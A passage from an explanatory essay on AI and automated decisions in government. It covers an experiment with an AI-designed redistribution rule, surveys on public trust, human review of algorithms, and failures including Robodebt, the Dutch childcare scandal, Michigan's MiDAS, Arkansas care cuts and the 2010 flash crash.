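Each rule has a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, the player who gave nothing finishes the round with 8.4 coins, while the one who gave everything has 4.4. A contributed coin returns only 0.4 coins to the giver, and in the experiment contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encouraged people to contribute but preserved the inequality they started with. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon contributed more, but the richer player did not because, as the table shows, that player puts in 5 coins and gets back 4.4.

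To find a more popular rule, the researchers first collected data from thousands of players and trained neural networks to imitate them. Training the AI on people directly would have been too slow and expensive. The simulated players also had to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout divided by the coins they had started with. The simulated players therefore chose rule A over rule B with a probability of:

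1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × d))

Here d is the difference in that ratio between the two rules, added up over ten rounds. If both rules pay a player equally well, d is 0 and the player is equally likely to vote for either. If rule A pays a player with 4 coins a total of 4 more than rule B does, d is 1 and the player votes for A about 80% of the time. A player with 10 coins would need 10 more to vote for A at the same rate, so the AI can win a poor player's vote with fewer coins.

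The AI then learned by reinforcement over millions of simulated games. Its opponent was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among the simulated voters. The AI had no memory of earlier rounds, so its payouts depended only on what the players received and contributed in the current one. This makes the AI's rule simple enough to show on a chart.

The result resembles the liberal egalitarian rule because it rewards people for the share of their coins they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It therefore compensates people for a poor start while punishing free riders, who benefit from the fund without paying into it.

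### How people voted

New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival. They knew the rules only as referees "A" and "B", and then voted for the one they wanted in a final paid game. The table gives the share of votes for the AI's rule:

| Rival rule | All groups | Most unequal groups (10, 2, 2 and 2 coins) | Equal groups (10 coins each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% | 57% | 71% |
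| Libertarian | 61% | 62% | 60% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54% | 44% | 65% |

The AI's rule clearly beat the first two rivals. Its lead over the best rival, the liberal egalitarian rule, was small and came mostly from the more equal groups. When Koster and colleagues combined the two most unequal settings, where redistribution mattered most, they found no reliable difference between the two rules.

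The researchers also compared the AI with human referees. They trained 61 former players for the role for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In groups where one player received 10 coins and the others 4, 63% of players preferred the AI. The human referees were less willing than the AI to give the richer player a low payout, and they did too little to reward poorer players who contributed generously. The referees had only three full practice games, so a professional with more experience might have done better.

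A second AI, trained on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, designed a more extreme rule. In unequal groups, this rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who had enough votes to win. But the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Overall, 57% of people preferred the first AI's rule. Designing a popular rule evidently required data on how people behave.

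### Does winning a vote make a rule legitimate?

The players had tried both rules and had money at stake, so their votes are better evidence of consent than an opinion poll about a system nobody has used. But the researchers designed the game and chose both rules, and players could not propose a different rule or campaign for one. They therefore lacked the power to set the agenda, which Erman and Furendal argue citizens must have.

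They also voted largely out of self-interest. The best predictor of a vote was which referee the player expected to earn more under, though views about fairness and the good of the group mattered too. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a related experiment in which people were taxed 30% of their earnings to support one of ten organisations. They could leave the choice to chance or pay for a say in it. The more influence they could buy, the more they were willing to pay for it, and the more honestly they paid their tax. However, most expected others to favour organisations they found acceptable themselves. Engel concludes that they valued a say mainly as a way to direct the money. If that is true of voters in general, a tax system that has won a vote could lose support quickly once people dislike its results.

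Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training an AI to win votes could lead to a "tyranny of the majority". In their game, the minority was the richest player, who could protect their interests by refusing to contribute, but someone who lives on benefits has no such power. The AI's rule also pays almost nothing to anyone who gives less than half of what they have. Outside the game, this could be harsh on people who contribute little because they are ill or caring for a child, since the rule would treat them as free riders.

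The final game gave outvoted players some protection, because the chance of using each rule matched its share of the vote. If three players chose A and one chose B, the group had a 25% chance of playing under B. A national tax law gives the losing side no such chance. The researchers suggest that designers could add protections for particular groups to the AI's objective, though someone would still have to decide which groups to protect and how much. They reject the idea of "AI government" and would let elected representatives decide whether to adopt any rule.

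### When people know that an algorithm is deciding

People might react differently if they knew that one of the referees was an AI. In *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) told participants whether a person or an algorithm would decide. Pairs of people earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. Either an uninvolved person or an algorithm would then divide the earnings between them. The algorithm based its choices on how people had redistributed money in an earlier study.

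More than 60% of participants chose the algorithm over a human. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to choose it to avoid a biased human, but the preference was just as strong when the human had no information that could lead to bias. People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were less likely to choose the algorithm.

Afterwards, participants were slightly more satisfied with decisions made by a person, even when the money was divided the same way. They most disliked divisions that followed no consistent principle of fairness, whoever had made them. They tolerated a division that differed from their own ideal if some principle could explain it. This supports publishing a schedule that can be checked by someone like Rosa, the mother whose benefit an AI cut without explanation.

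### AI alone, officials alone or both

The alternative to the algorithm in the game was a stranger, but in politics it is usually an elected government. In surveys on public decisions, people view AI acting alone less favourably. In a 2020 experiment, 572 people on a German survey panel answered questions about the European Union's annual budget. Some read that politicians decided how to divide it, some that an AI did, and others that an AI made proposals for politicians to approve.

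Respondents rated the AI alone as less legitimate than politicians on every measure. On a five-point scale, it scored about half a point lower for giving citizens a say and about a third of a point lower for the fairness of the process. Respondents also thought it less likely to achieve the budget's goals. When politicians made the final decision, the process and the results scored about as well as they did without AI. This combination still scored a quarter of a point lower for giving citizens a say than politicians alone, who scored only 1.9 out of 5. The respondents were volunteers and did not represent the German or EU public.

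Two of the same researchers later tested the combination on a more representative sample. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, surveyed 1,205 Germans in 2022 about where to build wind turbines. In one version, an AI suggested sites and a public authority approved them, while in the other a council of citizens made the suggestions. People again rated the AI version slightly lower for giving citizens a say, but there was no detectable difference in how they rated the process or the outcome. Because the AI replaced a citizens' council, the lower score may reflect the loss of the council more than dislike of AI. Describing energy supply as a national security issue did not make people more willing to accept the AI.

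Surveys elsewhere also find that people prefer AI as an adviser. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024) found in three British studies that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or experts. The Collective Intelligence Project put similar questions to 1,103 people in 69 countries. On spending local taxes, 48% wanted help from an AI in deciding and 28% wanted help from a person. Only 4% wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf. The participants were mostly under 35 and had reliable internet access, so the general public may be less keen on help from AI.

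In the same survey, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. But 66% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if its decisions were more accurate. Many people therefore seem to share Stone and Mittelstadt's view that performing well does not give a system the right to rule.

Acceptance also depends on what the AI would replace. Johnson and Zhang (2025) asked American parents how schools should allocate scarce tutoring. The parents considered algorithms fairer than traditional methods, especially lotteries. A ministry that wants to know whether people would accept an AI should therefore ask them to compare it with the current system.

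People may also change their minds as they learn more. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Compared with a description of human officials, describing the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, but it also raised people's sense that they were losing control from 4.1 to about 4.5.

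Other participants read about the same benefits and then about one of three risks: that the government would become dependent on AI, that nobody could understand its decisions, or that people could not challenge them. Each warning raised the sense of lost control to about 5.4 and reduced trust below its level with human officials. Around two-thirds of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

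Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which early benefits lead to wider use and the public only later becomes aware of the costs. Their experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it measured immediate reactions to a text rather than changes over years. It also gave no matching warning about human officials, who can be hard to understand or challenge too. Still, a government that wins support by advertising only faster service may lose that support when people find out the old system is gone.

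### The people whose benefits are at stake

Average opinion can hide the views of the people an AI would affect most. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys about welfare claims of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting for a human official's decision (for example, eight weeks) and getting a faster one from an AI that was 5% to 30% more likely to reject a valid claim. Many accepted a small loss of accuracy for a shorter wait, but people who received benefits were significantly more reluctant.

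People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients were better at predicting what non-recipients thought. The option to appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly.

A majority vote could easily override these objections. Suppose 60% of people without benefits would accept the AI, but only 30% of recipients would. If recipients make up a fifth of voters, as they did in the American sample, 54% of all voters would accept the AI, although 70% of the people whose claims it will decide would not. Taxpayers fund the system and also deserve a say, so this does not mean recipients should have a veto. But a government that looked only at the total would not learn that most recipients opposed the AI. The researchers recommend involving recipients in the design of such systems from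 the start.

### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

In these surveys, AI is more acceptable when officials make the final decision. European law also requires human oversight of some public systems. These arrangements protect people only if the officials can tell when the AI is wrong.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective, because the false sense of security they give helps agencies introduce faulty algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the damage.

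One possible reason for poor oversight is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite signs that it is wrong. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

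This result counts against the idea that officials defer to computers in particular. It does not show that officials are good at catching errors, because people can also rely too heavily on a human expert. The experiment also did not put participants under the pressure of hundreds of other cases.

In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Reviewers who behaved like this might correct an AI's random errors but leave its discriminatory ones in place. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits had made them more alert to discrimination, so officials elsewhere might not do as well.

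*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a more recent study by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, found that professionals often miss discrimination. The researchers tested 1,400 people who worked in recruitment and banking in Germany and Italy. The participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The study concerned hiring and lending, but a benefits official faces a similar difficulty. Discrimination, like the drift in Santoro's example of city investment, may show only across many decisions.

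### Ten thousand penalty notices a day

Even good reviewers need time. As an illustration, suppose a tax office's AI produces 10,000 penalty notices a day and 100 of them are wrong. A proper review takes 15 minutes, so checking every notice takes 2,500 hours a day, or about 313 reviewers working eight hours each. If the office checks a random 5% instead, it needs only 16 reviewers, but they will see about 5 of the 100 errors. If they recognise 60% of those, they catch about 3.

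| What the office reviews | Reviewers needed | Errors they see | Errors they catch | Wrong notices sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every notice | 313 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| A random 5% | 16 | 5 | 3 | 97 |
| A 5% selection that contains half the errors | 16 | 50 | 30 | 70 |

The office might try to save money by having 20 people approve all 10,000 notices. Each reviewer would then have less than a minute per notice, too little time to read the file. In *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, Hindi (2025) reports Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

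Reviewers can also cancel correct notices by mistake. If they do this to 2% of the 9,900 correct notices in a full review, they will cancel 198 valid penalties while catching 60 wrong ones. The office would lose revenue, and some firms that broke the rules would escape punishment by luck. A second reviewer could check each cancellation, but this would require more staff.

Selecting suspicious notices for review, as in the last row, catches ten times as many errors as a random sample with the same number of staff. But it misses errors that don't look suspicious, such as those from the faulty meter in the carbon levy. The office therefore also needs some random checks, and the reviewers need outside evidence.

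Reviewing a random sample is more useful for detecting a rise in the error rate than for catching individual errors. Suppose a software update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. The daily sample now contains about 25 wrong notices, and the reviewers catch 15 instead of 3. The office could notice the jump within a day, stop the notices and look for the cause. If many errors have the same cause, finding it could help the office correct hundreds of notices that nobody had reviewed. To do this, the office needs someone with the authority to stop the system, and a delay before the penalties take effect.

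The people who receive the notices can also reveal errors. If 30 of the 100 who are wrongly penalised object, they reveal ten times as many errors as the random sample does. Their objections help only if a person has enough time to read them, and the other 70 may pay because they do not understand the notice or cannot afford to dispute it.

All of these results depend on the assumption that reviewers recognise 60% of errors. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their human oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. The tax office could test its reviewers by adding 50 notices with known errors to their workload, while blocking those notices from being sent. If the reviewers found 30, the 60% estimate would be about right. If they found only 10, the office would know that its random checks were catching about one wrong notice a day.

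## Public records: automated benefit and debt decisions

Experiments suggest that officials often miss a computer's mistakes. Inquiries and court cases show what happened when governments let software help decide who had been overpaid, who had committed fraud and how much care a disabled person needed. The fullest records come from Australia, the Netherlands and the US states of Michigan and Arkansas. Most of the software followed fixed rules and none of it was an AI agent, but it had power over people with little money.

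### How Robodebt produced false debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated search for people who had received too much in benefits. Australians called it Robodebt. The department took a person's earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over the period the employer had given, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits:

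assumed fortnightly income = earnings in the period ÷ days in the period × 14

The law, however, based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefit. The job then ends, and from January to June the worker truthfully reports no income and receives the full benefit.

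The year's earnings are $13,000, or $500 for each of 26 fortnights. The software therefore calculates benefits as if the worker had earned $500 a fortnight while receiving them, which would reduce the entitlement to $300 a fortnight. The calculated overpayment is $2,600 over 13 fortnights, and a 10% penalty raises the debt to $2,860, although the worker owes nothing. The calculation would have been correct if the tax record had shown that the job ended in December, but employers did not have to report dates more precisely than the tax year.

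Irregular work is normal among people who claim benefits. According to Austaxpolicy, a blog on tax and welfare policy, only about 5% of people on the main unemployment and adult student payments had a stable income throughout the year, and less than 3% of those on youth payments did. Most of the others had fortnights when their income differed from their average by more than $200.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it bears on delegation to AI because the fault lay in the authority that officials gave to the result. The department used average income as a proxy for fortnightly income and treated it as enough to establish a debt. Anyone with a set of payslips could redo the calculation, yet the scheme took more than four years to stop. The same mistake could be much harder to see in a system that learns from data.

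### Who had to prove what

The department had compared tax records with reported income for years, but only to choose cases for investigation. Staff examined about 20,000 files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the person had to explain the difference or accept the debt. The Royal Commission into the scheme, in the overview reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), treats this change as central to the design, because the expected savings depended on using as few staff as possible. The first plan covered 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken about 43 years to examine at the old pace.

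The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but some of the income dated back five years and some employers had closed. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that most debts would be based on averages alone. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

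The case of Deanna Amato, a café employee who had received a student payment in 2012, shows how little an individual could do. *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019) sets out the facts agreed between her lawyers and the government. In 2018 the department claimed $2,924 from her, plus a $291 penalty. Even without the penalty, the claim was more than the $2,882 it had paid her for the weeks in question, because the calculation included a fortnight in which she had received nothing. The department sent the letters to an address she had left about three years earlier and kept writing there after one came back marked "return to sender". It then took her whole tax refund of $1,710. She learned of the debt months later, in January 2019.

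After Amato sued, the department used its legal powers to ask her employer and her bank for records. They showed that the department had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight but underpaid her by $485 overall.

A compliance officer had handled her case before the debt was issued. Under the officer's instructions, the averaged figure could count as "suitable information", but the income she had reported could not unless the department had already verified it. The officer's job was to carry out the procedure, with almost no freedom to question it.

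### Years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 ministers received a document saying that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal sent to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

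The harm became public soon after September 2016, when the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. Newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister explaining why averaging gave wrong results. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but ministers defended it in the media.

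The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Officials falsely told the Ombudsman's staff that the department had changed the plan to address the legal concerns raised in 2014. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report described the debts as accurate based on the available information, and ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

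People who appealed to a tribunal often won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied by debts calculated from averages, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. When the department lost, it recalculated the debt but did not appeal, so no higher body ruled on the method. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so the next person to appeal had to start from scratch. An appeals process can therefore correct individual mistakes for years without changing the rule that causes them.

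In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permitted, but the advice stayed in draft. Amato's lawsuit and an earlier one led the government to consult the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government stopped relying on them two months later.

Robodebt formally had nearly every safeguard that people now propose for AI. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, criticised the watchdogs as much as the department. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes her on the "ineffectiveness of what one might consider institutional checks and balances", including the Ombudsman, the tribunal and the privacy regulator.

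### Refunds, compensation and blame

The government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The court rejected claims based on averaging alone, but when the department recalculated with better evidence, it found that some of these people owed as much as it had taken or more.

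In 2020 the government promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. The court approved a further $112 million in 2021, when the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, changed that by publishing thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants then brought a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved up to $548.5 million more, bringing the combined total to almost six times the first settlement.

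The new money includes $475 million for compensation, of which $35 million is a commission for the company that funded part of the litigation. Most eligible people can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or an individual assessment that may bring much more. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the assessed payments to begin in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started. People had to register to receive anything, after the scheme had already required them to come forward with proof. About 125,000 registered, according to The New Daily (2026), so at least seven in ten of those with unlawful debts will get nothing from the new fund.

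The New Daily puts the cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The unlawful debts and the two settlements add up to roughly the same amount, so most of that figure appears to be money the government was never entitled to claim in this way. By a narrower measure, the government has refunded or committed up to $1.88 for every dollar it collected, not counting the cost of running the scheme or the Royal Commission.

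Individual blame has been limited. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, failed to ask why the need for legislation had disappeared, and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate them but later did. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The NACC referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

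The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with plain explanations, a clear route to review, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. Australia still had no such law in November 2026. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a news report from the Vietnamese outlet Tin Tức, says a member of parliament had introduced a bill in September. It also says that a tool now used to assess older people's home care often underestimates their needs, and that human assessors are not allowed to correct its results.

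### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare, and parents pay the rest of the bill themselves. For years the authority reclaimed the entire benefit if a parent could not prove that they had paid their full share. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 a year, the benefit covered €10,000 and the parent could show payments of only €1,800 instead of €2,000. The parent would have had to repay the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have reclaimed a few hundred euros at most. The authority also refused payment plans to many parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence.

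Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority introduced in 2013 to help choose which applicants to check. The model learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. An official reviewed those with high scores but received no explanation of the score. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It ruled this unlawful and discriminatory, because officials did not need that information to assess the risk, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

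The inquiries attributed less of the scandal to the algorithm than press accounts often do. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents for using a childminding agency that was under suspicion. In 2017, the Dutch Ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping the benefits of one such group of 232 families. Staff used nationality in their own searches too. After a report of possible fraud by some Ghanaian claimants, they requested a list of all applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

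The all-or-nothing rule came from officials' strict reading of the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Discrimination affected which parents were most likely to face the rule, but the rule would have ruined many even if the model had picked parents at random. Fixing only the bias in the software would have left this rule, the harshest part of the system, in place.

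Parents lost savings, homes and jobs. More than 1,600 children of affected parents spent time in care, but in 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no evidence that the scandal had made this more likely. The finding counts against reports that attribute every one of these placements to the scandal.

In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. Bill Shorten (2021), then an Australian opposition politician, contrasted this with Robodebt, over which no minister had lost office. The difference was smaller than it sounds, because the Dutch resignation came two months before a scheduled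 election, the ministers stayed on as caretakers, and Mark Rutte led the next government as well.

Compensation has been slow. In December 2020 the government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, partly because examining every file would take too long. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the authorities had accepted roughly 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses more than four years after the government fell.

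### Michigan and Arkansas

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud. One of its methods, much like Robodebt's, was to spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks and treat a mismatch with the worker's claims as a sign of dishonesty. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and could find the person guilty if no answer came within ten days. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, on top of the repayment, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

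Robert Charette reported the results of the state's own review in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. By August 2015, MiDAS had decided 40,195 fraud cases on its own, and 85% of those decisions were wrong. A person was involved in another 22,589 decisions, and 44% of those were wrong. The error rate was about half as high with human involvement, but the two groups of cases may have differed, and a 44% error rate in fraud decisions is still indefensible. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 cases.

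The agency stopped the fully automated decisions in 2015, after claimants had sued in federal court. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed to review past cases, and it refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state then settled for $20 million.

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. The system sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours. It cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not change the result.

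Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people who had lost care. As Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018, the litigation exposed mistakes that the state had missed. The software did not properly account for diabetes, and an error in how it handled cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours of care, mostly too few. No overall error rate exists, because how many hours a person needs is partly a matter of judgement.

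A state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm in May 2018 because the agency had not given the public adequate notice of the change. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the formula was medically sound. Caputo recommends borrowing this kind of control from administrative law. It worked here, but it took more than two years and left the agency free to adopt another algorithm by the proper procedure.

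### Stopping and reversing the decisions

| | Who raised the alarm | Time until it stopped | What money could not repair | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Recipients, welfare groups, tribunal members, journalists | 4 years and 4 months | Deaths, illness, years of distress | The government paid; corruption findings against two officials |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents and their lawyers, the Ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament | At least 5 years | Lost homes and careers, damage to family life | The government resigned; the state paid |
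| Michigan | Claimants, lawyers, journalists | Nearly 2 years | Bankruptcies, damaged reputations | The state paid |
| Arkansas | Disabled people, legal aid lawyers | More than 2 years | Care that people had gone without | The courts overruled the agency |

In all four cases, the first effective warnings came from the people affected or those who spoke for them. Routine supervision stopped none of the systems. Australian government lawyers had seen the problem before Robodebt began, but they had no power to stop it. Free legal help and published tribunal decisions are therefore part of human oversight, although most plans for AI oversight focus on staff inside the agency.

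The American systems, in Michigan and Arkansas, stopped sooner than the Australian and Dutch ones, and the reason seems to be how the courts dealt with the rule. Lawyers in both states could challenge the whole system. The Australian department avoided a general ruling by conceding individual cases, and the highest Dutch administrative court approved the harsh rule for years. Four cases are too few to prove this explanation, but a state could easily act on it by letting a tribunal suspend an automated rule after rejecting its results several times.

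Money was the easiest loss to repay, but repaying it was still expensive. Distributing the new Robodebt compensation may cost up to $60 million, or about 13 cents for each dollar in the fund. Much of the work is finding out what happened to each person years ago. The Dutch flat payment avoids some of this work, but it gives too much to parents with small losses and may leave those with large losses waiting for a separate assessment. Arkansas could restore a person's future hours of care, but not the care they had already missed.

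It would have been much cheaper for the department to ask Amato's employer and bank in 2018, before it took her tax refund. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. The Commission also recommended restoring a six-year limit on legal action to recover old debts. Delays for checks and disputes would be more valuable if an AI made decisions faster, because more money would change hands before anyone discovered a fault.

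### The systems that nobody investigates

These four cases are good evidence of how automated decision systems fail and how hard they are to stop, but not of how often they fail. Governments set up inquiries after disasters, not when a benefits system pays the right amount every month, so the records don't show how many similar systems worked properly.

Convincing evidence that an automated system works requires an outside check on a large number of individual decisions. An absence of scandal is not proof, as even Robodebt had a favourable report from the Ombudsman in 2017.

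Early in the pandemic, in 2020, the United States Congress granted households $1,200 for each adult and $500 for each qualifying child. The payment fell by 5% of income above a threshold, which was $75,000 for a single person, so a single person with no children and an income of $85,000 received $700. The tax agency calculated most payments automatically from returns it already held. Its inspector general reviewed more than 150 million payments and reported in 2021 that about 98% were for the correct amount.

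The agency used yearly income, as Robodebt did, but here the law defined the payment by yearly income, so the figure was not a proxy. The agency still made mistakes. It sent about $1.4 billion to people who had died, according to the Government Accountability Office, and some people who did not file tax returns had to wait or apply. An error rate of 2% meant some three million wrong amounts. These mistakes were easier to bear than Robodebt's, because a person who received too little could claim the rest on a later tax return, and nobody lost wages or a home over a debt inferred by a computer. The record supports automating payments under a clear formula much more strongly than automating accusations.

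## Financial records: automated trading and self-executing contracts

The Australian and Dutch benefit systems ran for years before anyone stopped them. Stock exchanges can halt trading within seconds and cancel some trades afterwards, so they have far more practice at reversing automated decisions. The programs in the best-documented cases followed fixed rules, as Robodebt did, but acted much faster and without a person approving each step.

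### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

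At 2:32 p.m., a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb.

That proxy failed when high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, started passing the same contracts among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official term for this, a "hot potato" effect. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders also pass 10,000 back and forth in that first minute, the program sells 1,800, even though no new investor wants to buy them. By 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than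 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, without anyone having to notice the problem. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the software pauses the market when the latest trade would set off a chain of these orders and push the price outside a fixed range. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini regained its loss within 23 minutes.

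But the exchange could stop only its own market. Shares traded elsewhere kept falling. More than two minutes after the pause ended, shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for one cent, according to CME Group, the exchange's owner. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some shares, but orders could go to other exchanges that had not slowed theirs. A market-wide circuit breaker would have stopped trading if the Dow Jones index had fallen 10%, but it fell less than that.

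Afterwards the exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011). They cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price. The rules let them choose that cutoff after the event, and the SEC (2010) said the process was not transparent to traders. For example, an investor whose stop-loss order sold a $40 share at $15 would have got the share back, while one whose order sold it at $17 would have lost $23.

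Small investors bore much of the loss. In *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, SEC chair Schapiro (2010) estimated that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of their stop-loss orders. As an illustration, she said they would have lost over $200 million if each order had sold at 10% below the day's closing price. An interviewer on Marketplace (2011) told her that some listeners also faced huge tax bills because of the forced sales.

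Finding the cause took much longer than stopping the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse by taking the last good prices before slower traders could. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with adding to the pressure on prices by placing large orders he never meant to fill. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The five-second pause responded to the falling price, so it worked without anyone knowing about him.

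### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, nearly collapsed on 1 August 2012 because of code it had stopped using in 2003. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to Power Peg, a function that split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when a counter showed that it had bought or sold enough. Knight left the unused function on its servers and moved the counter in 2005 without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

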